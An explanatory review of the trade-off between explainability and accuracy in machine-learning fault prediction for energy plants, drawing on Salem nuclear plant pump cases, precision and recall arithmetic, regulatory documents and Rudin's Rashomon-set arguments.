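# Explainability and accuracy in machine-learning fault prediction for energy plants

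## How fault prediction works and what it means to explain it

Fault prediction uses sensor data to warn that equipment is developing a fault, if possible early enough for staff to repair it before it breaks down. The term covers both detecting a fault and identifying it. Power stations and wind farms already log temperatures, currents, pressures and vibration, and have long set alarms on some of these measurements. Machine-learning models, which derive a decision procedure from past records, can use many more measurements at once. Explainability here means the extent to which an engineer can find out why a model raised a warning.

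### From sensor to work order

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey condenses its steam with water from the Delaware River. Each of its two reactor units has six large motor-driven pumps to supply that water. In the early summer of 2008, one pump motor began to run hot. Yarlett, Diggans and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the episode from plant records in *Integrated Risk-Informed Condition Based Maintenance Capability and Automated Platform*. The motor's stator, the fixed part that holds the windings, was at about 165°F for most of May. After a shutdown late that month, the motor restarted at the same temperature, but then climbed to 190°F and kept rising because the screens over its air intake had clogged. The plant took the pump out of service in mid-July. After the pump returned to service later that month, the stator settled at 160°F.

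Yarlett and colleagues took their training examples from episodes like this one. They got the fault and its approximate date from old work orders, and the pattern a model should recognise from the sensor history before the shutdown.

The plant computer records the pumps once a minute. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a study of the same pumps at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, reduces these records to one value an hour. Software then adds derived quantities, such as the difference between the river and outlet temperatures, the age of the motor, and the week of the year, which accounts for the seasons. In Yarlett and colleagues' system, one model classes each pump as healthy or unhealthy and attaches a probability. If the pump is classed as unhealthy, a second model identifies the most likely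 fault. The alarm record has fields for the pump, the time, the suspected fault, the sensors concerned, the days left before the condition worsens, and the maintenance task that would correct it.

Before that record leads to a work order, someone has to rank the job's urgency, match it to an existing maintenance plan, check parts and labour, and find a slot in the schedule. The Salem platform accepts the model's finding as valid without separate approval, on the grounds that such models are highly accurate, but planners review the diagnosis and the sensor data before the job goes ahead. An explanation of the alarm helps them because a planner who knows only that a pump is "unhealthy" cannot tell whether to send someone to clean a screen or to order a new bearing.

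The Salem system combines tasks that *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) treats separately. Anomaly detection determines whether something is wrong, fault diagnosis identifies what is wrong, and prognosis estimates the remaining useful life, or the time until failure. In the 2008 case, detection would be finding that the stator was too hot, and diagnosis would be finding that the cause was a clogged intake rather than, say, a misaligned shaft. Prognosis would be estimating how long the motor could keep running.

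Success at one task does not carry over to the next. Salem's fault-naming model scored above 99%, but all its examples of a clogged intake came from a single summer. Yarlett and colleagues trained the model on the first 599 data points of the event and tested it on the last 48, so the score is weak evidence that it would recognise a second clogging on another pump. Their forecasts reached at most two days ahead, which is some help with faults that the plant usually deals with within a week, but no help with maintenance planned thirteen weeks in advance.

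What counts as an explanation also depends on the task. Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, give the example of an overheating machine tool. The temperature reading explains why the fault was detected, but it may not show whether the cause is a bad thermostat, a coolant problem or a blocked nozzle, which diagnosis has to establish.

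### Rules, classical models and deep networks

The simplest rule-based model is an alarm limit. On Salem's pump motors, the outboard bearing has warnings at 175°F and 180°F and an automatic trip at 185°F. These limits apply to the bearing, so a stator at 190°F does not by itself trigger them. Experts can also write rules that combine several measurements. Argonne National Laboratory's diagnostic program, PRO-AID, uses a table of fault signatures, with a distinct pattern for each fault. The laboratory tested it on archived data from a feedwater pump, adding a 2% error to the flow sensor in one case, a similar error to the motor-power sensor in another, and a hidden increase in bearing friction in a third. The program diagnosed all three faults.

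A fixed alarm limit does not adjust for load or weather, so plants set it conservatively. Software can instead predict what a sensor should read under present conditions and raise an alarm based on the residual, the gap between the prediction and the measurement. Yarlett and colleagues applied such software to a Salem pump whose diffuser, a part that guides the water flow, came loose in April 2020. Motor vibration had reached an alarm state by 10 April, and the residual for motor current crossed its threshold on 18 April. Operators noticed trouble on 20 April. The comparison is retrospective, and nobody had to act on the alarms, but it shows how much warning plants can miss by relying on a fixed limit. The software also waits for a deviation to persist before it raises an alarm, to reduce nuisance alarms.

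Classical models take their conditions or weights from data. Logistic regression, one of the plainest, adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose, as an invented example, that z = 0.2 × (T − 190), where T is the stator temperature in °F. The probability of a fault is about 0.7% at 165°F and 50% at 190°F. Each extra degree multiplies the odds by about 1.22, a figure an engineer can dispute. A decision tree instead uses a sequence of questions, such as whether the stator is above 175°F and, if so, whether the temperature difference between inlet and outlet water is normal. A normal difference would point to a problem with the motor's own cooling, and a high one to debris in the condenser.

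Some classical models are harder to follow. Boosted trees, the method behind both Salem classifiers, build many decision trees in succession, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and add up their outputs. When Walker and colleagues tuned such a model, they allowed between 10 and 250 trees, with a maximum depth of between 10 and 45 levels. A person can trace one path through one tree but can't keep the sum of two hundred in mind, and in this respect boosted trees are like deep networks.

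A deep network passes its inputs through several layers of learned weights that have no direct meaning to a reader. *CEEMDAN-Based Multiscale CNN for Wind Turbine Gearbox Fault Detection* (2026) applies such a network to vibration data. CEEMDAN is a way of splitting a signal into simpler oscillations, and a CNN, or convolutional network, slides small learned filters along its input. Seven accelerometers, each taking 40,000 samples a second, recorded the vibration of healthy and damaged gearboxes. Each example is half a second of vibration, or 20,000 numbers. No single number means anything to a technician, so explanation is difficult even before the network processes the data.

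An autoencoder is a network trained only on healthy data to reproduce its own input. It reproduces normal readings closely but distorts readings unlike any in its training data. The system raises an alarm when the reproduction error, for instance the sum of the squared differences across all sensors, exceeds a threshold. The method needs no examples of faults, which is a considerable advantage where faults are scarce. Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich (2024), in *CARE to Compare*, assembled 89 years of SCADA data (the routine measurements that a plant's supervisory control system logs, here as ten-minute averages) from 36 wind turbines, and could label only 44 run-ups to a fault. Work on deep anomaly detectors for such data continues, as in *Trans GAN-WT* (2026). An autoencoder's alarm indicates only that the readings are unusual and does not identify a fault.

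### Recall, precision and rare faults

Whether one model is more accurate than another depends on what one counts. Recall is the share of real faults that the model flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real faults:

recall = true alarms / (true alarms + missed faults)

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. One pump produces 10,000 hourly readings in a little under fourteen months, and 20 of them precede a fault. The model has a recall of 95% and raises an alarm on 1% of the healthy readings.

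| | Precedes a fault | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19 | about 100 | about 119 |
| No alarm | 1 | about 9,880 | about 9,881 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Precision is 19 out of 119, or about 16%, so about five alarms in six are false. The model catches 95% of faults and misclassifies only 1% of healthy readings, but faults are so rare that the false alarms still outnumber the faults it catches. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about ten false alarms and raise precision to roughly 66%. Plain accuracy, the share of all readings classified correctly, is close to useless here because a model that never raised an alarm would score 99.8%, higher than the 99.0% of the model in the example.

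This arithmetic matters when interpreting published figures. On data from March 2020 to January 2021, Salem's healthy-or-unhealthy classifier had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.63 for unhealthy readings, so it missed more than a third of them and raised practically no false alarms. Yarlett and colleagues blame a high rate of false positives, which seems inconsistent with that precision. They had discarded most of their healthy readings to bring the two classes closer in size. Precision measured on this more balanced data is a poor guide to precision in service, where healthy hours far outnumber the rest and are the main source of false alarms.

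Fault predictions must also be timely, because a model that flags only the last hour before a breakdown detects the fault too late to help. Gück and colleagues therefore use one score to measure how well a model detects anomalies, recognizes normal operation, avoids false alarms, and gives early warning. Their labels are somewhat uncertain because nobody knows exactly when a turbine began to go wrong.

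### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An engineer can get a reason for an alarm in two ways. One is to use an interpretable model, whose workings a person can follow, like the logistic regression above. The other is to apply a separate method to a model after training, which gives a post-hoc explanation. At Salem, where boosted trees identify the fault, Yarlett and colleagues used a feature attribution method called SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the prediction. For one hour on 13 April 2020, while the loose diffuser was getting worse, the largest share went to vibration at the motor's running frequency. A vibration specialist can use that information, though it does not show how the trees calculated the prediction.

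Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a post-hoc explanation must differ from the original model somewhere, because an explanation that matched it in every respect could replace it. Faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model computes, is therefore important. An explanation can seem plausible to an engineer even if it is unfaithful.

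Cummins and colleagues found that some researchers treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms, some distinguish between them, and others treat one as a subset of the other. ISO (2025), the international standards body, has issued a technical specification that covers both terms. Rudin's distinction holds whichever terms are used for its two sides.

"Following" a model can mean more than one thing. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent. One is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. An alarm limit easily meets this standard, but an otherwise simple model can fail it just by being too large. One of the wind farms in Gück and colleagues' collection supplies 957 features for each time step, and no one would work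 through a logistic regression with 957 weights by hand. Lipton points out that a long rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Decomposability requires less, only that each input, weight and calculation has its own meaning. The regression with 957 weights might qualify if its inputs mean something to the person using it. A vibration analyst would recognise the 45 frequency measures that Yarlett and colleagues derived from each pump's vibration sensors, but a control-room operator might not. Weights can also mislead. Lipton notes that the apparent effect of vaccination on flu risk can change sign depending on which other variables the model includes, and two temperature sensors on the same motor could plausibly cause a similar problem.

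Algorithmic transparency concerns a procedure, but the sources differ on which one. Lipton means the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will converge on a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee in advance for a deep network. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) uses the term for the process that leads from input to output, and Walker and colleagues follow that usage. Lipton's version matters for a plant that retrains its models after every major overhaul, because it bears on whether the new model will behave as expected.

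The survey rates single decision trees and logistic regression models as transparent in all three senses if they are small, and tree ensembles and neural networks as transparent in none. Walker and colleagues classify boosted trees and neural networks the same way in their review of six model types. Classical models therefore include both transparent and opaque types, a difference that comparing "machine learning" with "deep learning" can hide.

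The trade-off claim is that the models that predict faults most accurately are also the hardest for people to understand, so a plant must give up some accuracy to gain explainability, or the reverse. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. Theoretical arguments address whether any loss of accuracy is unavoidable or only common. Comparisons of interpretable and opaque models on the same plant records measure the loss directly, and simulators and test rigs supply examples of faults that are rare in working plants. Regulators' and operators' documents indicate how much explanation a plant needs. Whether a post-hoc explanation can make up for an opaque model is a separate question. The evidence on it consists of case studies of the explanation methods, tests of their faithfulness, and studies of what operators and maintenance staff do with the results.

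## Why operators and regulators ask for reasons

Plant staff and regulators ask for reasons behind a fault prediction for different purposes, and only some of these require an account of how the model works. Someone deciding whether to stop a pump mainly needs to know about the pump, while checking whether the model has learned a coincidence in the records requires information about the model itself. Official documents tend to use "explainability" for both, but the difference matters to a plant because staff can gather evidence about a pump even when they can't tell how the model works.

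### What a justification is for

The most pressing decision is whether to shut equipment down or keep it running. Staff must weigh how likely the fault is, how fast it is developing and what a stop would cost. At Salem, for example, taking a circulating-water pump out of service can reduce the unit's electrical output. Most of the evidence for this decision concerns the equipment. A second temperature reading or a look at the intake screens can show that a motor is overheating, whatever led the model to raise the alarm. When there is no time for such checks, the model's track record matters more, but staff can learn how often its alarms are right without knowing how it calculates them.

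Sending a technician to the right part also depends mainly on evidence about the equipment. A feature attribution can shorten the search by pointing to a sensor, but that sensor may be some distance from the fault. When a motor overheated at Salem in 2008, a faithful explanation could have sent the technician to the stator, while an unfaithful one could by luck have sent them to the clogged screens.

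Inspecting the equipment does not reveal that a model relies on an artefact of its data. *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption* (Agarwal, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports that the temperature of a pump motor's outboard bearing rises and falls with the seasons. Since Salem's examples of a clogged intake all came from one summer, a model trained on them could learn to associate clogging with July. Inspections would still confirm its alarms whenever an intake clogged in July. An engineer who could read the model's rules might notice this dependence on the season. A test on an intake that clogged in October would also expose it, but the Salem data contained no such case.

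A plant also needs a record of who decided what, and why. Walker and colleagues note that nuclear operators are licensed and legally responsible for their decisions, whether or not a model guided them. They conclude that operators must understand how the algorithm reaches its output, but responsibility alone does not establish that. Operators are just as responsible when they act on a pressure gauge, and they can rely on it without having examined its electronics because they know the plant calibrates it. A usable record would include the alarm, the model version, the readings staff checked, and the name of whoever accepted or overrode the recommendation.

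Nuclear operators know their instruments unusually well. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) point out in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits and easily see when one is not working as expected. They lose that ability with a black-box model.

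A regulator's requirements depend on what the plant claims the model does. If the plant relies on the model for safety, it has to show how the model can fail and what would happen if it did, which requires some explanation of how the model works. If the plant uses the model only to save on maintenance and leaves protection to conventional systems, its safety case depends mostly on those systems.

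### More than one source of data

Staff at nuclear plants avoid basing a decision on a single source of data. Operators compare redundant instruments that measure the same quantity (a channel check) or consult a different kind of instrument. Walker and colleagues derived the idea of "trust but verify" from this habit. They argue that staff would probably reject a model if the plant forced them to make decisions in a way that contradicts their safety culture, so the plant should offer the model as one more source of data. By their definition, people trust the model when they follow its recommendation, and verify it when they also evaluate other information.

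The screen that the Idaho team designed with Salem's owner is an example. It displays the diagnosis and the model's confidence beside current plant readings, failure thresholds, a forecast for the next 24 hours and the historical distribution of a chosen measurement. It also shows feature attributions, but most of the screen is evidence about the pump. If the model diagnoses fouling, a build-up of debris in the condenser's water boxes, while the water is warming by its usual amount, an operator can doubt the diagnosis without knowing anything about the model.

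This kind of verification has gaps. The screen mostly shows measurements that the model has already used, so if a temperature sensor drifts, both the model and the operator's check may be wrong. A separate instrument or an inspection would provide an independent check. Staff also receive no alarm to verify when a model misses a fault, as Salem's classifier did for more than a third of unhealthy readings. Checking also takes time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes in *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) that a system that needs full supervision may lose much of its benefit.

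The three regulators also warn that some users will second-guess every output of an AI system, while others will assume it is always correct and stop monitoring it because it usually works. The second group no longer serves as a backup, even if the plant's procedures still depend on one.

Walker and colleagues add a software check that measures how far a new set of readings lies from the nearest example in the training data and warns staff when the distance is large. It requires neither an explanation nor an inspection. The distance is the largest difference on any single input, after putting all inputs on a common scale. They tested this on unusual data points with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The forest's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value for only 43% of the points at a distance below 5 and, after an uneven decline, for 4% of those beyond 15.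 The model was badly overconfident at every distance, but a distance warning would at least have flagged the worst cases.

### What a wrong prediction can cost

A nuclear plant relies on its safety-related equipment to shut the reactor down, keep it cool and contain radioactive material in an accident. When other equipment fails, the main cost is usually lost output and repairs. Walker and colleagues class Salem's circulating-water system as non-safety-related and say the industry's current machine-learning work is directed at such systems. To extend machine learning to a safety-critical system, a US plant would have to apply to the NRC for a licence amendment.

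Most AI applications in nuclear plants are still pilots, according to the IAEA. Some utilities have nevertheless begun to schedule maintenance by the equipment's condition instead of at fixed intervals, and the agency cites the monitoring centre of Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility. Analysts who monitor equipment this way work with operations and engineering staff to assess alerts from anomaly detectors. On a wind farm, which has no reactor, a failing gearbox mostly costs money, although a fire or a broken blade can endanger people.

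The three regulators sort uses of AI by how much a failure would affect safety or security and how much the system does without a human. Advice on a circulating-water pump would probably fall into the least serious of the four categories. A model that helps staff maintain a safety system is more serious, because an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety. Staff have time to verify its output before acting, and the regulators want a robust process for doing so. Staff may not have time to verify the output of control and protection software, so either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to limit the consequences when it fails.

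The category depends on how the plant uses the model as well as on the equipment. The regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data from a nuclear plant's turbine and finds work that the plant could cut. Less maintenance makes spurious turbine trips more likely, and these can trip the reactor, which puts unnecessary demands on its safety systems. Because the plant uses the model's output to justify doing less, the main hazard is the faults the model misses, and these give staff no alarm to verify. The same model would pose much less risk if the plant used it only to add warnings to its existing maintenance.

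### What the documents require

None of the main official documents on AI in energy plants requires an interpretable model. Besides the papers by the three nuclear regulators and the IAEA, the most relevant documents are the NRC's assessment of its own rules, the European Union's AI Act (2024), and *Ethical AI Use in the Energy Sector* (2025) by Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain.

| Document | Legal force | What it asks for |
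|---|---|---|
| The three regulators' paper | None | The simplest suitable technology, knowledge of how the system can fail, and independent safeguards |
| NRC assessment | None itself, but the existing regulations bind plants | Compliance with existing rules, with further guidance in some areas |
| IAEA report | None | A level of explainability that suits the application |
| EU AI Act | Binding on high-risk systems, in stages | Output that users can interpret, human oversight, and evidence of accuracy |
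| Ofgem guidance | Good practice | Transparency and oversight in proportion to risk |

The three regulators state that their paper represents neither requirements nor guidance. The closest they come to preferring interpretable models is citing a principle from engineering standards that technology should be as simple as possible so that engineers can analyse how it fails. They also write that it is not currently feasible to interpret how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. This claim is too broad, because they define AI as technologies that learn from data or experience. That definition would include a decision tree with four questions, whose outputs anyone can trace to its inputs.

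In October 2024 the NRC published an assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found the framework generally sufficient for AI, with some areas where clarification or guidance might help. (Since an executive order of September 2026, the agency has called the technology "super intelligence", a term that covers the same systems, according to its *Super Intelligence* page.) *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists eight categories of potential gaps, including periodic testing, software for critical applications, and human actions assumed in the rules, but explainability is not one of the eight. The proposed guidance would cover data quality, tests for rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing and documentation of computations and predictions. A plant could address all of these with an opaque model.

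NRC staff ranked both new rulemaking and leaving things as they are among the least desirable options. Dennis warns that without guidance, both the applicant and the evaluator will struggle to tell whether a submission is complete. A plant that wants to use a fault predictor for a safety purpose therefore faces binding rules but has little guidance on how much explanation would satisfy them.

The IAEA, which addresses the trade-off most directly, describes deep networks as highly accurate but hard to interpret. It says that greater explainability may reduce accuracy, and that explainability usually comes first in safety-critical applications. The agency labels its recommendations as expert opinion, not a consensus of its member states, and its passage on explainability cites no measurements. Walker and colleagues also call the trade-off inherent, but the two statements are not independent,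 since the IAEA singles out V. Agarwal of the United States for thanks and Vivek Agarwal co-wrote the Idaho report. Both documents are better evidence of industry opinion than of model performance.

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. A safety component either fulfils a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. A model that only advises on when to service a gearbox would often fall outside this definition, but one that stops a turbine to prevent an accident could fall within it. Suppliers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must design it so that people can oversee it. An opaque model can meet these requirements if it has suitable instructions or tools. The act also gives people a right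 to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but explicitly excludes decisions made with critical-infrastructure systems.

The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category, so a plant's start date depends on the amending legislation as well as the original text. Ofgem's guidance creates no new legal duties. Energy companies remain subject to their licences and existing law, and under the guidance they can choose a type of model and match their safeguards to the risk.

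### Testing and fallback instead of an explanation

Plants accept many components because they perform well, and arguably they should treat fault predictors the same way. A plant could test the model on records not used to train it, run it alongside existing monitoring, and track its errors. It could also keep conventional alarms and trips in place, such as the automatic trip on Salem's pump motors, which works whether or not anyone understands the model. The IAEA describes a staged introduction of this kind, in which a system at first only makes recommendations while normal operations continue, and takes on more if it performs well. The three regulators also accept that a plant may be able to trust the overall design rather than the AI component if conventional systems limit what the component can receive and send.

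The regulators reply that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety, and that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. Fault prediction also has few faults to test on. A model with a true recall of only 55% would still catch all five faults in an independent test about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, a plant would need to test the model on 59 independent faults without a miss. Gück and colleagues could label fewer faults than that in their whole wind-turbine collection. Monitoring after installation adds cases slowly, and a change to the equipment or the model can make the earlier cases less relevant.

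In an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project, regulators, plant operators and developers worked through a mock safety case for a closely related use of AI, monitoring a nuclear plant in real time (*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, Nuclear News, 2026). According to the agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they concluded that explainable AI is essential to support a safety justification, but insufficient by itself where the safety implications are high. Plants would still depend on defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. The participants also wanted justifications that people can quantify and audit, and a list of influential sensors may not meet that standard.

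An explanation can expose a model's dependence on the calendar or on a faulty sensor, which a test with five faults would probably not reveal, but it gives no estimate of how many faults the model will miss. How useful the explanation is depends on what else would catch those faults. If the model only adds warnings about a circulating-water pump, and the plant keeps every existing alarm and inspection, testing and monitoring are probably enough, and an explanation mainly saves the planner time. If the plant cancels inspections because the model has raised no alarm, it removes some of the checks that justified using the model without an explanation.

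## The theoretical case for and against a trade-off

People usually accept an opaque model because they expect it to predict faults better than a readable one. The statistician Leo Breiman set out this expectation in 2001, and engineers writing about energy plants still repeat it. Later theoretical work suggests that the gap in accuracy should be small for some kinds of plant data and considerable for others.

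### From Breiman to the DARPA chart

Breiman was mainly criticizing his fellow statisticians, many of whom fitted linear models and drew conclusions from the coefficients without checking how well the models predicted. He preferred to judge a model by its predictions, and wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" (quoted in Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). He called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. The methods of the time seemed to support his view. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, while his random forests predicted better but were unreadable.

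Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at the company Fair Isaac, disagreed in a published comment. A points-based scorecard at the company had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman dismissed the case as an exception.

The best-known chart of the trade-off comes from DARPA, the US defence research agency. David Gunning presented it in August 2016 to researchers interested in a new funding programme, in slides titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (also the title of the 2019 survey). The chart plots about fifteen learning techniques by prediction accuracy and explainability. Neither axis has a scale, and the slide is labelled "notional". Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data. The programme aimed to create techniques that were more explainable and still performed well, which would make little sense if the trade-off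 were unavoidable.

Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), wrote that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning often the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees the reverse. Walker and colleagues later repeated this for nuclear plants in nearly the same words, but without the "seems". They also reproduced a chart of the same kind, labelled "synthetic", but then treated the trade-off as a hypothesis and tested it on Salem's pump data.

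Reviews of fault prediction contain similar assumptions. Maged and colleagues infer from the wide use of post-hoc explanations in fault detection that engineers prefer performance to interpretability. That is weak evidence that opaque models are more accurate, since engineers may choose them because the software is convenient or because they expect better accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence Based Prognostic Maintenance of Renewable Energy Systems* (Afridi, Ahmad and Hassan, 2021) lists interpretability among the challenges of predictive maintenance in wind, hydro and solar power, but a model can be hard to interpret without being more accurate.

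### Rudin's reply

Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between explainability and accuracy a myth. The objection concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as tables in which each column stands for something a person understands. On such data, Rudin argues, there is often no significant difference after preprocessing between deep networks or boosted trees and much simpler models, such as logistic regression or a short list of rules. This may not hold for a particular pump.

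The disagreement is partly about which models count as simple. By 2025 Rudin had concluded that Breiman was thinking mainly of linear models and CART trees. This matters because simple models can differ in accuracy. Suppose a fault means that water flows through a pipe when its valve is closed, or doesn't flow when the valve is open. No weighted sum of the valve and flow readings can separate faults from normal operation, so logistic regression on them fails. A decision tree that splits on the valve reading and then the flow reading classifies every case correctly and is easy to read.

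CART trees have a different weakness. The algorithm picks one question at a time by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole, so a poor result may reflect the search and not the limits of small trees. Newer algorithms look for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where size might be the number of end points in a tree. If λ is 0.01, the tree gets another end point only if that cuts the error by at least one percentage point. This is a hard computation, which Breiman could not have attempted on the computers of 1984, but Rudin reports that current software finds accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

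Rudin also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. Her example is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions on New York's power grid, using records that included dispatchers' typed trouble tickets and cable data from the nineteenth century. On the same version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team used logistic regression, power engineers could comment on the model, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. This is one researcher's account of one project, and it concerns a grid rather than a plant, but the same mechanism would apply in plants.

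### Why many good models make a simple one likely

To explain why simple models should do well, Rudin and her colleagues start from another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the best:

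R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the loss of model f, for instance the share of readings it misclassifies, and f* is the model with the lowest loss. If ε is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon ratio as the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class.

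Suppose that 500 models in a large class are simple enough to read and are scattered through it at random. If 1% of the class is good, the chance that at least one of the 500 is good is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The chance falls to 39% if only 0.1% is good, and to about 5% if 0.01% is. The published calculation also allows for sampling error in the data. For a class of 100,000 models, it requires 526 simple ones for 99% confidence when 1% of the class is good, and 5,156 when 0.1% is.

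Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that real simple models are not scattered at random. A more realistic version of the argument relies on approximation. A decision tree is a step function, and with enough steps it can follow a smooth curve closely. If every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and the loss changes only gradually between neighbouring models, the simple model will be nearly as good. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) uses this idea to estimate a minimum number of simple models. If the Rashomon set is packed with balls that do not overlap, each wide enough to be sure of containing a simple model, the set has at least as many simple models as balls. A larger set therefore guarantees more of them. The argument fails if the simple models are all confined to one small region of the class, as linear models are in the valve example.

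Noise tends to enlarge the set. A problem is noisy in this sense when the inputs do not fully determine the outcome, or when some of the recorded outcomes are wrong. If a fraction ρ of the labels flips at random, a model's error rate e becomes

e(1 − 2ρ) + ρ

If a complex model misclassifies 5% of readings and a simple one 8%, flipping 10% of the labels raises their error rates to 14% and 16.4%. The gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.4, so with ε at 2.5 points the simple model enters the set.

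Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that analysts' own habits add to the effect. Noise makes the loss vary more from case to case, which tends to widen the gap between a model's results on training data and on new data. An analyst who checks against held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. Good models make up a larger share of that class (a higher "Rashomon ratio"), because each extra level of a tree adds far more bad models than good ones, and one of those good models may be simpler still. When the researchers added label noise to real datasets, the best tree depth fell. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed more complex models. They prove some steps under stated assumptions, but say the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

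Nobody can list every model in a large class, so *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several different algorithms and comparing their scores as an indirect check. If boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort. The check needs care on plant data because faults can be few. With 20 faults in the test set, each fault changes recall by five percentage points, so methods can look alike or different by chance.

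### What the argument does not prove

The argument is about how small the difference in accuracy between simple and complex models is likely to be, and whether an analyst with limited data could exploit it. It doesn't show that a simple model always matches a complex one. If a class of complex models includes all the simple ones, its best member is at least as accurate as the best simple model.

The guarantee in the 2019 paper also depends on something no one can verify, namely that some simple model would be nearly as good as the best complex one on all future data. Even granting that, the training loss of the best simple model may exceed the true loss of the best complex one by ε plus a sampling term. For a loss between 0 and 1, at 95% confidence, this term is

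√(ln 20 / 2n)

where n is the number of independent examples. With 10,000 examples it is 1.2 percentage points. With 44, the number of labelled run-ups to a fault in Gück and colleagues' wind-turbine collection, it is 18 points. Hundreds of hourly readings from one overheating motor do not count as hundreds of independent examples, so for most plants the guarantee is too loose to exclude a gap that would matter.

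The choice of loss also matters, particularly when faults are rare. In the earlier pump example, a model that never raises an alarm misclassifies only 0.2% of readings. With ε at 1%, that model is in the Rashomon set however good the best model is, so the set includes a model that is as simple as possible but detects no faults. A plant would have to use a loss that gives more weight to missed faults. One option is to average the share of faults missed and the share of healthy readings flagged. This gives a loss of 50% for the model that never raises an alarm, compared with 3% for the original model in the pump example.

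If the outcome itself is random, no model can do much better than a simple one. But if the noise comes from wrong dates on work orders, it only hides the difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. In the calculation above, the complex model still makes three fewer mistakes per hundred readings when judged against the correct labels. Wrong dates also tend to mislabel runs of consecutive hours, whereas most of the theory assumes independent random flips. A plant that found no gap on badly labelled records should therefore be more cautious about concluding that there is none.

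A good simple model also doesn't necessarily show why the equipment is failing. Two models with the same loss can rely on different sensors and miss different faults, which is why Breiman distrusted colleagues who drew conclusions about how nature works from a single fitted model. *No silver bullet* also argues that explanations taken directly from interpretable models can contain redundant conditions. Suppose a decision tree first checks vibration and reports a fault if it is high, and otherwise reports a fault if the stator is above 175°F. For a hot motor without high vibration, the path is "vibration not high, stator above 175°F", but the vibration condition is irrelevant because the tree would report a fault for any motor that hot. A technician could waste time on that condition.

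### When complexity should help

A complex model should outperform a simple one when the relation between the inputs and the fault is complicated, the training data cover the conditions in which the plant will run, and there are enough independent examples. If the relation is simple, the extra flexibility doesn't help. If coverage is poor or examples are few, a flexible model can fit coincidences in the sample, such as the season in which Salem's intakes clogged.

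Noise makes the third condition harder to meet, and it is central to Rudin's 2025 argument. Very large networks dominate problems where the input determines the answer, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. Rudin says they have not brought similar gains where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, and that they cannot. The second claim seems too strong, given how much of the supporting evidence is experimental, but the distinction between the two kinds of problem is useful for sorting plant data.

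*Psychological AI* cites a review of 97 studies of forecasting methods in which complexity raised the error by 27% on average, and suggests that simple models do best where the problem is ill-defined and changes over time. Those studies compared forecasting methods in general, not fault predictors, but the findings may still apply to energy plants, where replacing sensors and overhauling pumps changes the relation that a model has learned.

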